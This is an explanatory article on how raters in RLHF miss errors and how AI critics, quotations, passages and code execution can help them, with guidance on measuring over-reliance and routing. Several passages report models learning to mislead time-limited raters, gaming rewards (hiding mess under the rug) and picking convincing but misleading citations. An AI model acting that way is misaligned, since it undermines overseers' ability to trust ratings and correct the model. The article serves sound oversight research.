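# How verification tools and AI critics help raters find errors in model responses

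## Why raters miss errors and how they can be helped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. A developer pays raters (also called labelers, annotators or contractors) to compare or score a model's responses, then adjusts the model to write more of what they rated highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals and values.

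The method depends on raters noticing what is wrong with a response. When they miss an error, the training rewards it. Researchers have tried to help raters with verification tools and critics. A verification tool lets a rater check a response against something outside it, such as web search results, a quotation from a source or the output of running the code. A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique identifying specific flaws in the answer.

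### How a missed error becomes a rewarded one

RLHF runs in four steps.

1. The developer gives the model a prompt and samples several responses to it.
2. Raters compare the responses, or score them one by one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would judge a response.
4. The developer optimises the first model against the reward model. The first model writes responses to a great many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

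The reward model is there because people are too slow and too expensive to score every response in step 4. Where raters compare pairs, developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a noisy reading of a difference in quality. The reward model gives every response a number r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

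If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only through those choices.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) discusses a wrong line of code that looks right. ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". Its answer used Python's `startswith()` to check whether the file's path starts with the directory's path. But the path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function will open files in any directory whose path starts that way.

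Suppose a rater sees this answer next to a second one that does the check correctly with a longer, less familiar function. The rater tests both on a file inside the directory and on a file somewhere else entirely, and both give the right result. The rater picks the first because it is easier to read. In step 3, the reward model's score for the `startswith()` version goes up and its score for the correct version goes down. Because reward models generalise, scores for similar code also rise a little. In step 4, the model starts to write more code of this kind.

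One mistaken verdict among many thousands does little harm, and random mistakes would mostly cancel out. Flaws that most raters miss in the same way are more harmful because the resulting mistakes all skew the verdicts in the same direction.

A developer might not notice that some preference labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, took a public dataset of comparisons, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the pairs, and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of labels wrong, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for better and worse responses, a more sensitive measure, halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model and about 33% for a larger one with 2 billion parameters. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly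 destroyed the signal, while swapping the easiest 30% left it largely intact. Pairs that differ by a subtle error are presumably among the hardest. The swaps were artificial and both models were small, so the exact thresholds may not hold for commercial systems. But wrong labels do get into real training data. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

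### Why raters miss errors

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes raters' simple mistakes to limited time, attention or care, and considers this problem tractable. It classifies as "fundamental" the problem that people can give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and plenty of time.

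McAleese and colleagues found that human reviewers caught far fewer of the bugs that people had been paid to insert in code than language models did, even though the reviewers could run the code and consult manuals. The reviewers came from the pool that rated responses for ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer. After looking through the reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three explanations, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote short reviews with few comments, they often lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

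Errors are harder to find in long responses because there are more claims to check. Mistakes in raters' labels can also lead a reward model trained on them to give longer responses higher rewards, regardless of quality. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which left the labels with no information.

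Raters also tend to miss factual errors when a response sounds assertive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of model responses and another to mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. In a second experiment, they used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully annotated a subset of the responses themselves as a reference. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially when the text was assertive. Perceived assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that having made the reference annotations themselves is a weakness.

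The researchers also included responses written for a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. Their general impression of a response had influenced their judgement of its facts.

Some raters may also underreport errors to save work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which studied people checking AI-generated labels, found a weak tendency to do this. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

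A study by Wu suggests that many raters have only a weak understanding of what made one response better than another. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two responses and then explain the choice, but in 200 trials the explanation page showed the response they had rejected. They did not notice the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant chose a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". The explanation page did not show the two responses side by side, so the study did not directly test whether raters can find errors.

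### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

If raters have predictable blind spots, training a model to earn high ratings might move its errors into them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three things that are easily confused: whether a response is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and what reward it earns in training. Because the reward is designed to match the rater's judgement, it has the same weaknesses.

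The study used two tasks with gold labels, meaning reference judgements that count as correct. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program. The program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, and could write and run their own tests. Raters did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

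For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

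| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong responses that raters accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since raters used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it (558 seconds against 540). After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and some passed every test that the rater wrote.

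The result drew a lot of attention, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious problems in the code behind it. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. A model trained this way often cannot find the right answer, and its reward does not depend on finding it, so it has little to gain except by sounding convincing.

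Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer base model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. When they went back to the truncated passages, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so truncation alone cannot explain that pattern. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task, where the code had also truncated around a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions these restrictions.

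The criticism seems largely right. The 2024 experiment does not establish that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead raters, and its models, with about 7 billion parameters each, are long out of date. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the use of misleading language. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. But the study counted kinds of language, not errors that raters overlooked.

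Before any RLHF, experienced raters with a financial incentive to be right accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong responses in Wen and colleagues' study. The dispute over the study's rewards doesn't affect this result, because those rewards had not yet been used.

### What a tool or a critic adds

With a verification tool, here an environment for running code, the rater can confirm the error in the earlier `startswith()` line without relying on anyone's opinion. The rater can call the function on "/safedir_private/keys.txt" and watch it open a file it should have refused. But running the code shows only what happens on the inputs the rater thinks to try. Wen and colleagues' programming raters had this tool and still misjudged nearly a third of the programs the model wrote before RLHF.

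A critic can show a rater which input to try. CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, commented that the check on this line is insecure because users could exploit it with symbolic links or similarly named directories.

The idea of helping raters is older than today's chat assistants. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. That is impractical for every training example, so the developer uses a quicker check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under the rug. They called this problem "scalable oversight" and mostly proposed ways to apply a few careful judgements to many cases.

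*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed improving the judgements themselves by having AI agents trained on a user's feedback help the user evaluate the next agent, which then helps with the one after it. Later authors changed the meaning of "scalable oversight" accordingly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) prefers "amplified oversight", and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses both terms interchangeably to mean using AI to extend the reach of human judgement.

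### When checking is no easier than finding

Leike and colleagues base their scheme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Tools and critics depend on the slightly more specific assumption that checking a flaw that has been pointed out is easier than finding it. This clearly holds for the `startswith()` line, because a rater needs some knowledge of how people attack file systems to find the flaw but only one function call to check it.

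Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as an exception, because the answer contains nothing to inspect and the rater has to solve the problem from scratch. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to judge than to produce. Yet the reading task in Wen and colleagues' study was almost exactly that, a choice between two answers with an argument attached, and raters got over 40% of cases wrong even before RLHF. Some arguments supported the wrong answer with real quotations from the passage. A rater can confirm in seconds that a quotation is genuine, but has to read the passage to find out whether the rest of it contradicts the quotation.

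McAleese and colleagues warn that raters may also struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims. A rater who does not know a Python library will have trouble judging a comment about it, and if the comment describes an error that is not in the code, the rater may mark down a correct answer. Checking the flaws that a critique names also does not show whether it missed others.

Experiments can measure how often these failures occur, but Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that raters most need help with.

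## Measuring whether assistance improves ratings

To test whether an assistant helps raters, a developer needs items with a known right answer. Without them, a drop in scores could mean either that raters are catching more errors or that they are accepting false complaints about good responses.

McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that raters had marked as flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The critic probably exposed real errors, but nobody had established which answers contained one, so some of the lower ratings may reflect errors that the critic invented and the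 reviewers believed.

### Where the right answers come from

One way to get gold labels is to ask experts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested fact-checking assistance on 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority decided the gold label. The researchers used single sentences because reliable labels for whole responses were harder to collect. This excludes errors that only appear across a whole response, such as an important omission.

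Experts also make mistakes in the gold labels, and these distort the results most when the AI is accurate. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 yes-or-no items and gets 900 right, but 5% of the gold labels are wrong at random. Then 45 of its correct verdicts will be marked wrong, along with 95 of its 100 incorrect ones, so almost a third of its 140 apparent errors are errors in the labels. A rater who correctly agrees with the AI on those 45 items will seem to have copied its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* required its datasets to have at least 90% label accuracy, so this effect could still occur.

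When errors are planted, no expert is needed to find them. McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert bugs and describe each one, so the researchers could check whether a reviewer had found it. But these bugs were on average more severe and harder to catch than those raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, and they did not follow the pattern of mistakes that models naturally make. An answer may also contain other flaws that nobody recorded. The test also needs to include sound answers, because otherwise a rater who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

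A developer can also reuse errors that an earlier rater found. McAleese and colleagues collected programming answers from regular ChatGPT training that a rater had scored low and whose problems the rater had clearly explained. These errors are more realistic because the model made them without being prompted to. But they also tend to be easy to find, since a person already caught each one without help. Such a collection omits errors that every rater missed, so an assistant that helps only with those would appear to provide no benefit.

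Planted errors and previously found errors have nearly opposite weaknesses as tests, so helping raters find more of both kinds is more convincing than a larger improvement on only one. Expert labels are still needed to judge whether a response is right overall, but Jain and colleagues expect them to become harder to collect as models improve.

### Why agreement and flaw counts mislead

Agreement between raters is easy to measure because it requires no gold labels, but AI assistance can increase agreement without making raters more accurate. Suppose two raters each judge 70% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 58% of items, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. If they instead always follow the verdict of an AI that is also right 70% of the time, they agree on every item but each is still right on only 70%.

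Agreement with the AI also doesn't measure whether assistance improves ratings. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines "agreement fraction" as the share of a person's decisions that match the system's, so a person who copies every decision, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

Raters sometimes agree more because they have accurate information to check critiques against. McAleese and colleagues found that raters who compared critiques agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug in the code. Higher agreement alone is not evidence of accuracy, because raters also agree when they all copy the same wrong verdict.

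The number of flaws that raters report can also be misleading. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked raters to list flaws in summaries and gave some of them eight critiques written by a model (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and gave those summaries an average score of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

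Raters who see many critiques might accept some that are wrong. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues used summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. Each writer described the intended flaw, then checked whether the raters had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid. Assisted raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (71% with assistance, 73% without), while their number rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary.

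Most of the additional criticisms of the misleading summaries were real. The check relied on the writers' own judgement of which criticisms were valid, and it did not cover the model-written summaries, where the lower scores are harder to interpret.

A critic can also raise the number of errors found by reporting more problems. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to contain invented errors and trivial complaints. They therefore had people score separately whether a critique caught the known bug and whether it reported false or trivial problems. A test of assisted raters likewise needs to measure both how many faulty responses they catch and how many sound ones they mark down.

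### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Overall accuracy is the share of items on which the rater's verdict matches the gold label. It can hide a large loss. If the AI's accuracy is a, then

rater's accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

where q₁ is the rater's accuracy on items the AI gets right and q₀ is the rater's accuracy on items the AI gets wrong. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a rise of one point in q₁ makes up for a fall of nine points in q₀.

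Raters over-rely on an assistant when they follow it when it is wrong and so do worse than they would alone. They under-rely on it when they stay wrong although the assistant was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance more simply as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. But a rater who accepts incorrect advice might have made the same mistake without it, so measuring the harm requires knowing what the rater would have done alone.

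One way to measure whether assistance improves ratings is to have each rater answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

| First answer and advice | Rater keeps the first answer | Rater switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
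| Rater wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the top row where the rater rightly kept the first answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the bottom row where the rater rightly switched.

These ratios contain more information than the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the rater adopts the AI's answer. Suppose two raters each disagree with the AI on 100 yes-or-no items, of which the AI has 60 right. Both switch on 65 items, so their switch fractions are the same. The first rater switches on 45 of the 60 items where the AI is right and 20 of the 40 where it is wrong, and ends up with 65 correct answers. The second switches at random, on 39 of the 60 and 26 of the 40, and ends up with 53. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that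 the switch fraction describes how people rely on an AI, and that measuring whether that reliance is appropriate is harder.

Asking raters to answer before they see the AI's advice may change how much they rely on it. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely less when they have to decide first. A test of this kind could therefore underestimate over-reliance in a job where the advice is on the screen from the start.

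Jain and colleagues instead compared separate groups of raters with and without assistance. They measured under-reliance as how often assisted raters were wrong when the AI's verdict was right. They measured over-reliance by checking whether assisted raters made more mistakes than unassisted ones when the AI's verdict was wrong.

The unassisted group matters because items an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. On the items where the AI was least confident, raters who saw no AI output were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and about 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who tested only assisted raters could mistake a gap like that for over-reliance on the AI.

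Jain and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this method. They sorted items by the AI's final verdict, but some groups saw only the evidence the AI had gathered. That evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, so good performance by those groups does not show that they resisted misleading information.

### Opportunity, risk and the limit on routing

A developer need not accept the rater's verdict on every item. Routing means choosing, for each item, whether the AI's or the rater's judgement counts. Its potential depends on two quantities that *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* defines as shares of all items:

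- **Opportunity (Ω):** the rater is right and the AI is wrong.
- **Risk (R):** the rater is wrong and the AI is right.

Let B be the share of items that both the AI and the rater judge correctly. The AI's accuracy is then B + R, and the rater's is B + Ω. A perfect router picks the correct judgement whenever the AI or the rater is right, so its accuracy is B + Ω + R.

Perfect routing therefore beats the AI by Ω and beats the rater by R. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, R is larger than Ω, and the gain over the AI is the smaller quantity, Ω. If the rater is more accurate, Ω is larger than R, and the gain over the rater is again the smaller quantity, R. In both cases,

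gain over the better single source = min(Ω, R)

This is an upper limit because no real router can always pick whichever of the rater and the AI is right. A router that uses the AI's verdicts by default improves on them only if it sends the rater more items where only the rater is right than items where only the AI is right.

The limit depends on both the accuracy of each source and whether the sources fail on the same items. If two sources are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the opportunity and the risk are 21% each, and perfect routing would reach 91%. If they fail on exactly the same items, routing cannot improve on 70%.

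An invented example shows how assistance can raise accuracy while lowering this limit. Of 1,000 items, the AI gets 700 right.

| | Unassisted raters | Assisted raters |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 700 the AI gets right | 560 (80%) | 644 (92%) |
| Right, of the 300 the AI gets wrong | 120 (40%) | 66 (22%) |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 71% |
| Opportunity | 12% | 6.6% |
| Risk | 14% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy with perfect routing | 82% | 76.6% |
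| Better single source | AI, 70% | Assisted raters, 71% |
| Possible gain from routing | 12 points | 5.6 points |

With assistance, raters answer 84 more items correctly where the AI is right and 54 fewer where the AI is wrong, so overall accuracy rises by three points. But the number of useful corrections, meaning items that the rater gets right and the AI gets wrong, falls from 120 to 66, and the possible gain from routing drops by more than half.

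The value of assistance depends on how the developer uses the ratings. If one rater's verdict settles every item, assisted raters are the best choice, at 71%. With routing, unassisted raters could be more useful, even if the router is mediocre. For example, if the router sends them 60 of the 120 items where they would correct the AI and mistakenly sends 30 of the 140 where they would overrule a right answer, 730 of the 1,000 verdicts are right, or 73%. If it mistakenly sends 55 of the 140, accuracy falls to 70.5%, slightly below that of assisted raters alone.

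Assistance reduces raters' mistakes from 320 to 290, but increases the number that the AI also makes from 180 to 234. If the AI tends to miss particular kinds of error, the assisted ratings contain more of its bias. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may add their own biases while removing some human ones.

The pattern is realistic. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured an opportunity of about 13% for unassisted raters, and raters corrected the AI less often when given either form of assistance the paper tested.

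### Designing the test

The comparison should include an unassisted group that works at the same time as the assisted ones, because raters improve with practice. Unassisted raters in Jain and colleagues' pool averaged 75.1% in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% in the third. If the researchers had compared an assisted group from the third wave with the first-wave baseline, they could have credited the assistant with several points that came from practice.

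They report that routing worked about two points better with evidence-assisted raters than with unassisted ones. But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, and the assisted round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some assisted raters may already have had practice. They acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high scores.

Each group needs different raters, because people who have used the assistant may carry over what they learned or remember an item. For their main comparison of ten conditions, Jain and colleagues divided the pool into ten separate groups. Saunders and colleagues gave each summary to six raters, one per condition, and made sure none had seen the text before. The developer should also assign raters to groups at random. The records behind *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* do not establish that assignment was random, so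 the study treats its differences between groups as observational.

The groups must also have the same number of ratings per item, and the software must process those ratings in the same way. In that study, older data raised the unassisted group's average to 7.26 ratings per item on one dataset, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted groups. Each group's verdict was its most common answer, so the larger panels made unassisted raters look better than assisted ones. If individual raters are right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. On another dataset, the software silently discarded 25.8% of unassisted ratings because of their formatting, but only 0.08% from one of the assisted groups, whose interface restricted what people could type. The researchers found and corrected both problems, either of which could have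 produced a false result.

Recording how long raters take shows how much extra time any improvement requires. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, assistance made little difference to rating time. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy. Slow assistance should also be compared with hiring more raters. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters scored 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per item.

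Finally, the developer should split the results by whether the AI was right, using the output that each rater saw. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* had to use the model's separate answers to the same questions instead. On two datasets, the model could search the web when it produced those answers but the assistant could not, so an item could count as one the AI got right even though the rater saw wrong advice.

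The split also requires enough AI errors. If the AI is right on 95% of 1,000 items, only 50 remain for measuring useful corrections. With one rating per item in each group, even a fall from 40% to 22% would be barely distinguishable from chance. The same study therefore looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected a dataset on hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%.

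Selecting hard items makes overall accuracy unrepresentative of ordinary work, but the developer can recalculate it for ordinary work from q₁ and q₀. With the rates from the invented example and an AI that is right 95% of the time, unassisted raters would be 78% accurate and assisted raters 88.5%, even though assistance nearly halves the share of AI errors that raters correct. This assumes that raters check just as carefully when the AI is rarely wrong, which only a test with rare errors could confirm.

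## Giving human raters evidence and ways to run checks

A verification tool lets a rater check whether a passage supports a claim, or whether a program gives the right output, instead of deciding from memory whether the claim is true. These judgments are usually easier, but a response can pass these checks and still be wrong.

### Models that supply their own evidence

Searching the web for every claim is slow for raters, and different raters would find different pages. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) instead fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to do the searching in a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, and replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link or quote an extract. The browser stored each extract with its page title and domain name. The model then wrote an answer from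 these extracts, with numbered references.

Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, spending around ten minutes on each pair. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the references were and marked how well each claim was supported before choosing the better answer, though most of these steps were usually optional.

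Raters judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without having to do independent research. Nakano and colleagues argue that this is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true, and that developers can write clearer instructions for it. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, but this figure does not show how much the references helped, because there was no matching group without references.

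The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. With references removed, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true. In one of the failures, it cited an unreliable source to claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

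Nakano and colleagues warn that their method for training WebGPT rewards the model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Citations also make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. Most of WebGPT's remaining false statements on ELI5-style questions were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, and raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

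DeepMind's GopherCite made the evidence faster to check by placing one short quotation beside each answer. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) restricted the model so that, when writing a quotation, it could only produce text that appeared in the source. Raters then marked whether the answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they needed any other information, they had to mark the answer unsupported.

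GopherCite's best answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set from ELI5. When it declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions whose answers had the lowest reward-model scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

### What a genuine quotation leaves open

The GopherCite study paired the same correct answers, taken from an existing dataset, with different evidence. Raters marked 3.5% of the answers as plausible and supported when the evidence was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19.1% when it was the article's first sentence, and 83.5% when it was a passage chosen by a person. The raters were following their instructions, but a reward model trained on such ratings would score correct answers lower if their quotations were poor.

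False answers can also have good supporting quotations. On TruthfulQA, raters marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The correct answer is harder to support because few pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings. Rewarding a model for answers it can support with quotations can therefore push it toward the false one.

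A verbatim quotation proves only that the words appear on the page. The page may be unreliable, or the next paragraph or most other sources may contradict the quotation. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that genuine quotations could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

Menick and colleagues also note that short quotations cannot support every kind of claim. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is easy to believe, but proving it from quotations would mean checking every president's occupations. Other claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument connecting them. To expose selective quotation, they suggest having a second model look for evidence against the claim.

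### Passages compared with explanations

Reading passages takes time, so a developer might have a model read them and explain its verdict to the rater. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims from a set of 200, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset in which people had used facts from Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool others.

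One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT's verdict in the single explanation was right for 78% of the claims.

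| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Raters' overall accuracy was 59% with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations, compared with 2.53 with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, raters were less accurate than those who had no help.

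Many raters said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Raters who correctly rejected an explanation usually did so because it contradicted itself. Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not solve the problem. Raters who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the passages.

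Explanations would look even better if the AI were more accurate. If it were right 90% of the time and the accuracies in the table stayed the same, raters would score 81.8% with explanations and 76.5% with passages. But they would still correct only 35% of the AI's mistakes with explanations, compared with 54% with passages. A developer who wants raters to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore prefer passages, even if overall accuracy is somewhat lower. The study used a 2023 model and only 16 people per group, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

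The search for passages may miss the relevant ones. In Si and colleagues' study, it found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of claims, and raters were less accurate on the rest. One rater looked for evidence for the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, found only a couple of tours, and judged the claim true anyway.

Later studies support the preference for sources. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the details contained planted errors. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than those given the whole article, with comparable accuracy. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors.

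That comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. The software selected passages that shared words with the answer being checked, so it could miss a contradiction worded differently. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be better for complicated answers.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were most accurate on wrong answers when they saw sources but no explanation, and on correct answers when they saw both.

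### Getting raters to use the evidence

Evidence helps only if people read it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research showing that people often do not check linked sources, and that they engage more with evidence shown within the answer, for example behind a dropdown button. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a chatbot can refer to an official report without showing any of it, and that a genuine source may be hard to identify or inspect.

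Highlighting can reduce how much raters need to read. *HoT* (2025) tested responses in which a model had highlighted the facts it used from the question. With the highlights, people took nearly 25% less time to decide whether a response was correct. But the paper cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate, so developers should measure missed errors as well as speed.

More detailed evidence does not always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that matches each claim in an answer about research papers with evidence from those papers. In a test with 26 researchers, the tool lowered their trust in the answers compared with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from using the evidence properly. Paid raters working under time limits could easily have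 the same trouble.

### Running code and tests

When a response is code, raters can run it and see what it does. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built BigCodeArena, a public site that runs code from two anonymous models and shows the results side by side. Visitors can click through the web page or game, edit the code and run it again before they vote. The site shows the results only after both programs have finished, so that a faster model does not win votes for its speed.

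In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. Reading the code did not show which was better, but running it made this obvious. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations, 4,731 of which involved running the code and had a usable vote. These votes show which program people preferred, but not whether they found its bugs, such as a security flaw in a gallery that looks excellent.

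Raters also have to choose to run the code. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) notes that programmers run AI-generated code less often than they skim it or rely on type checks. Once raters have an output, they need to know what it should have been. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes checks that introduce an independent point of comparison, such as checking the output against a result worked out by hand, from useful checks that do not, such as running the code and looking at the output.

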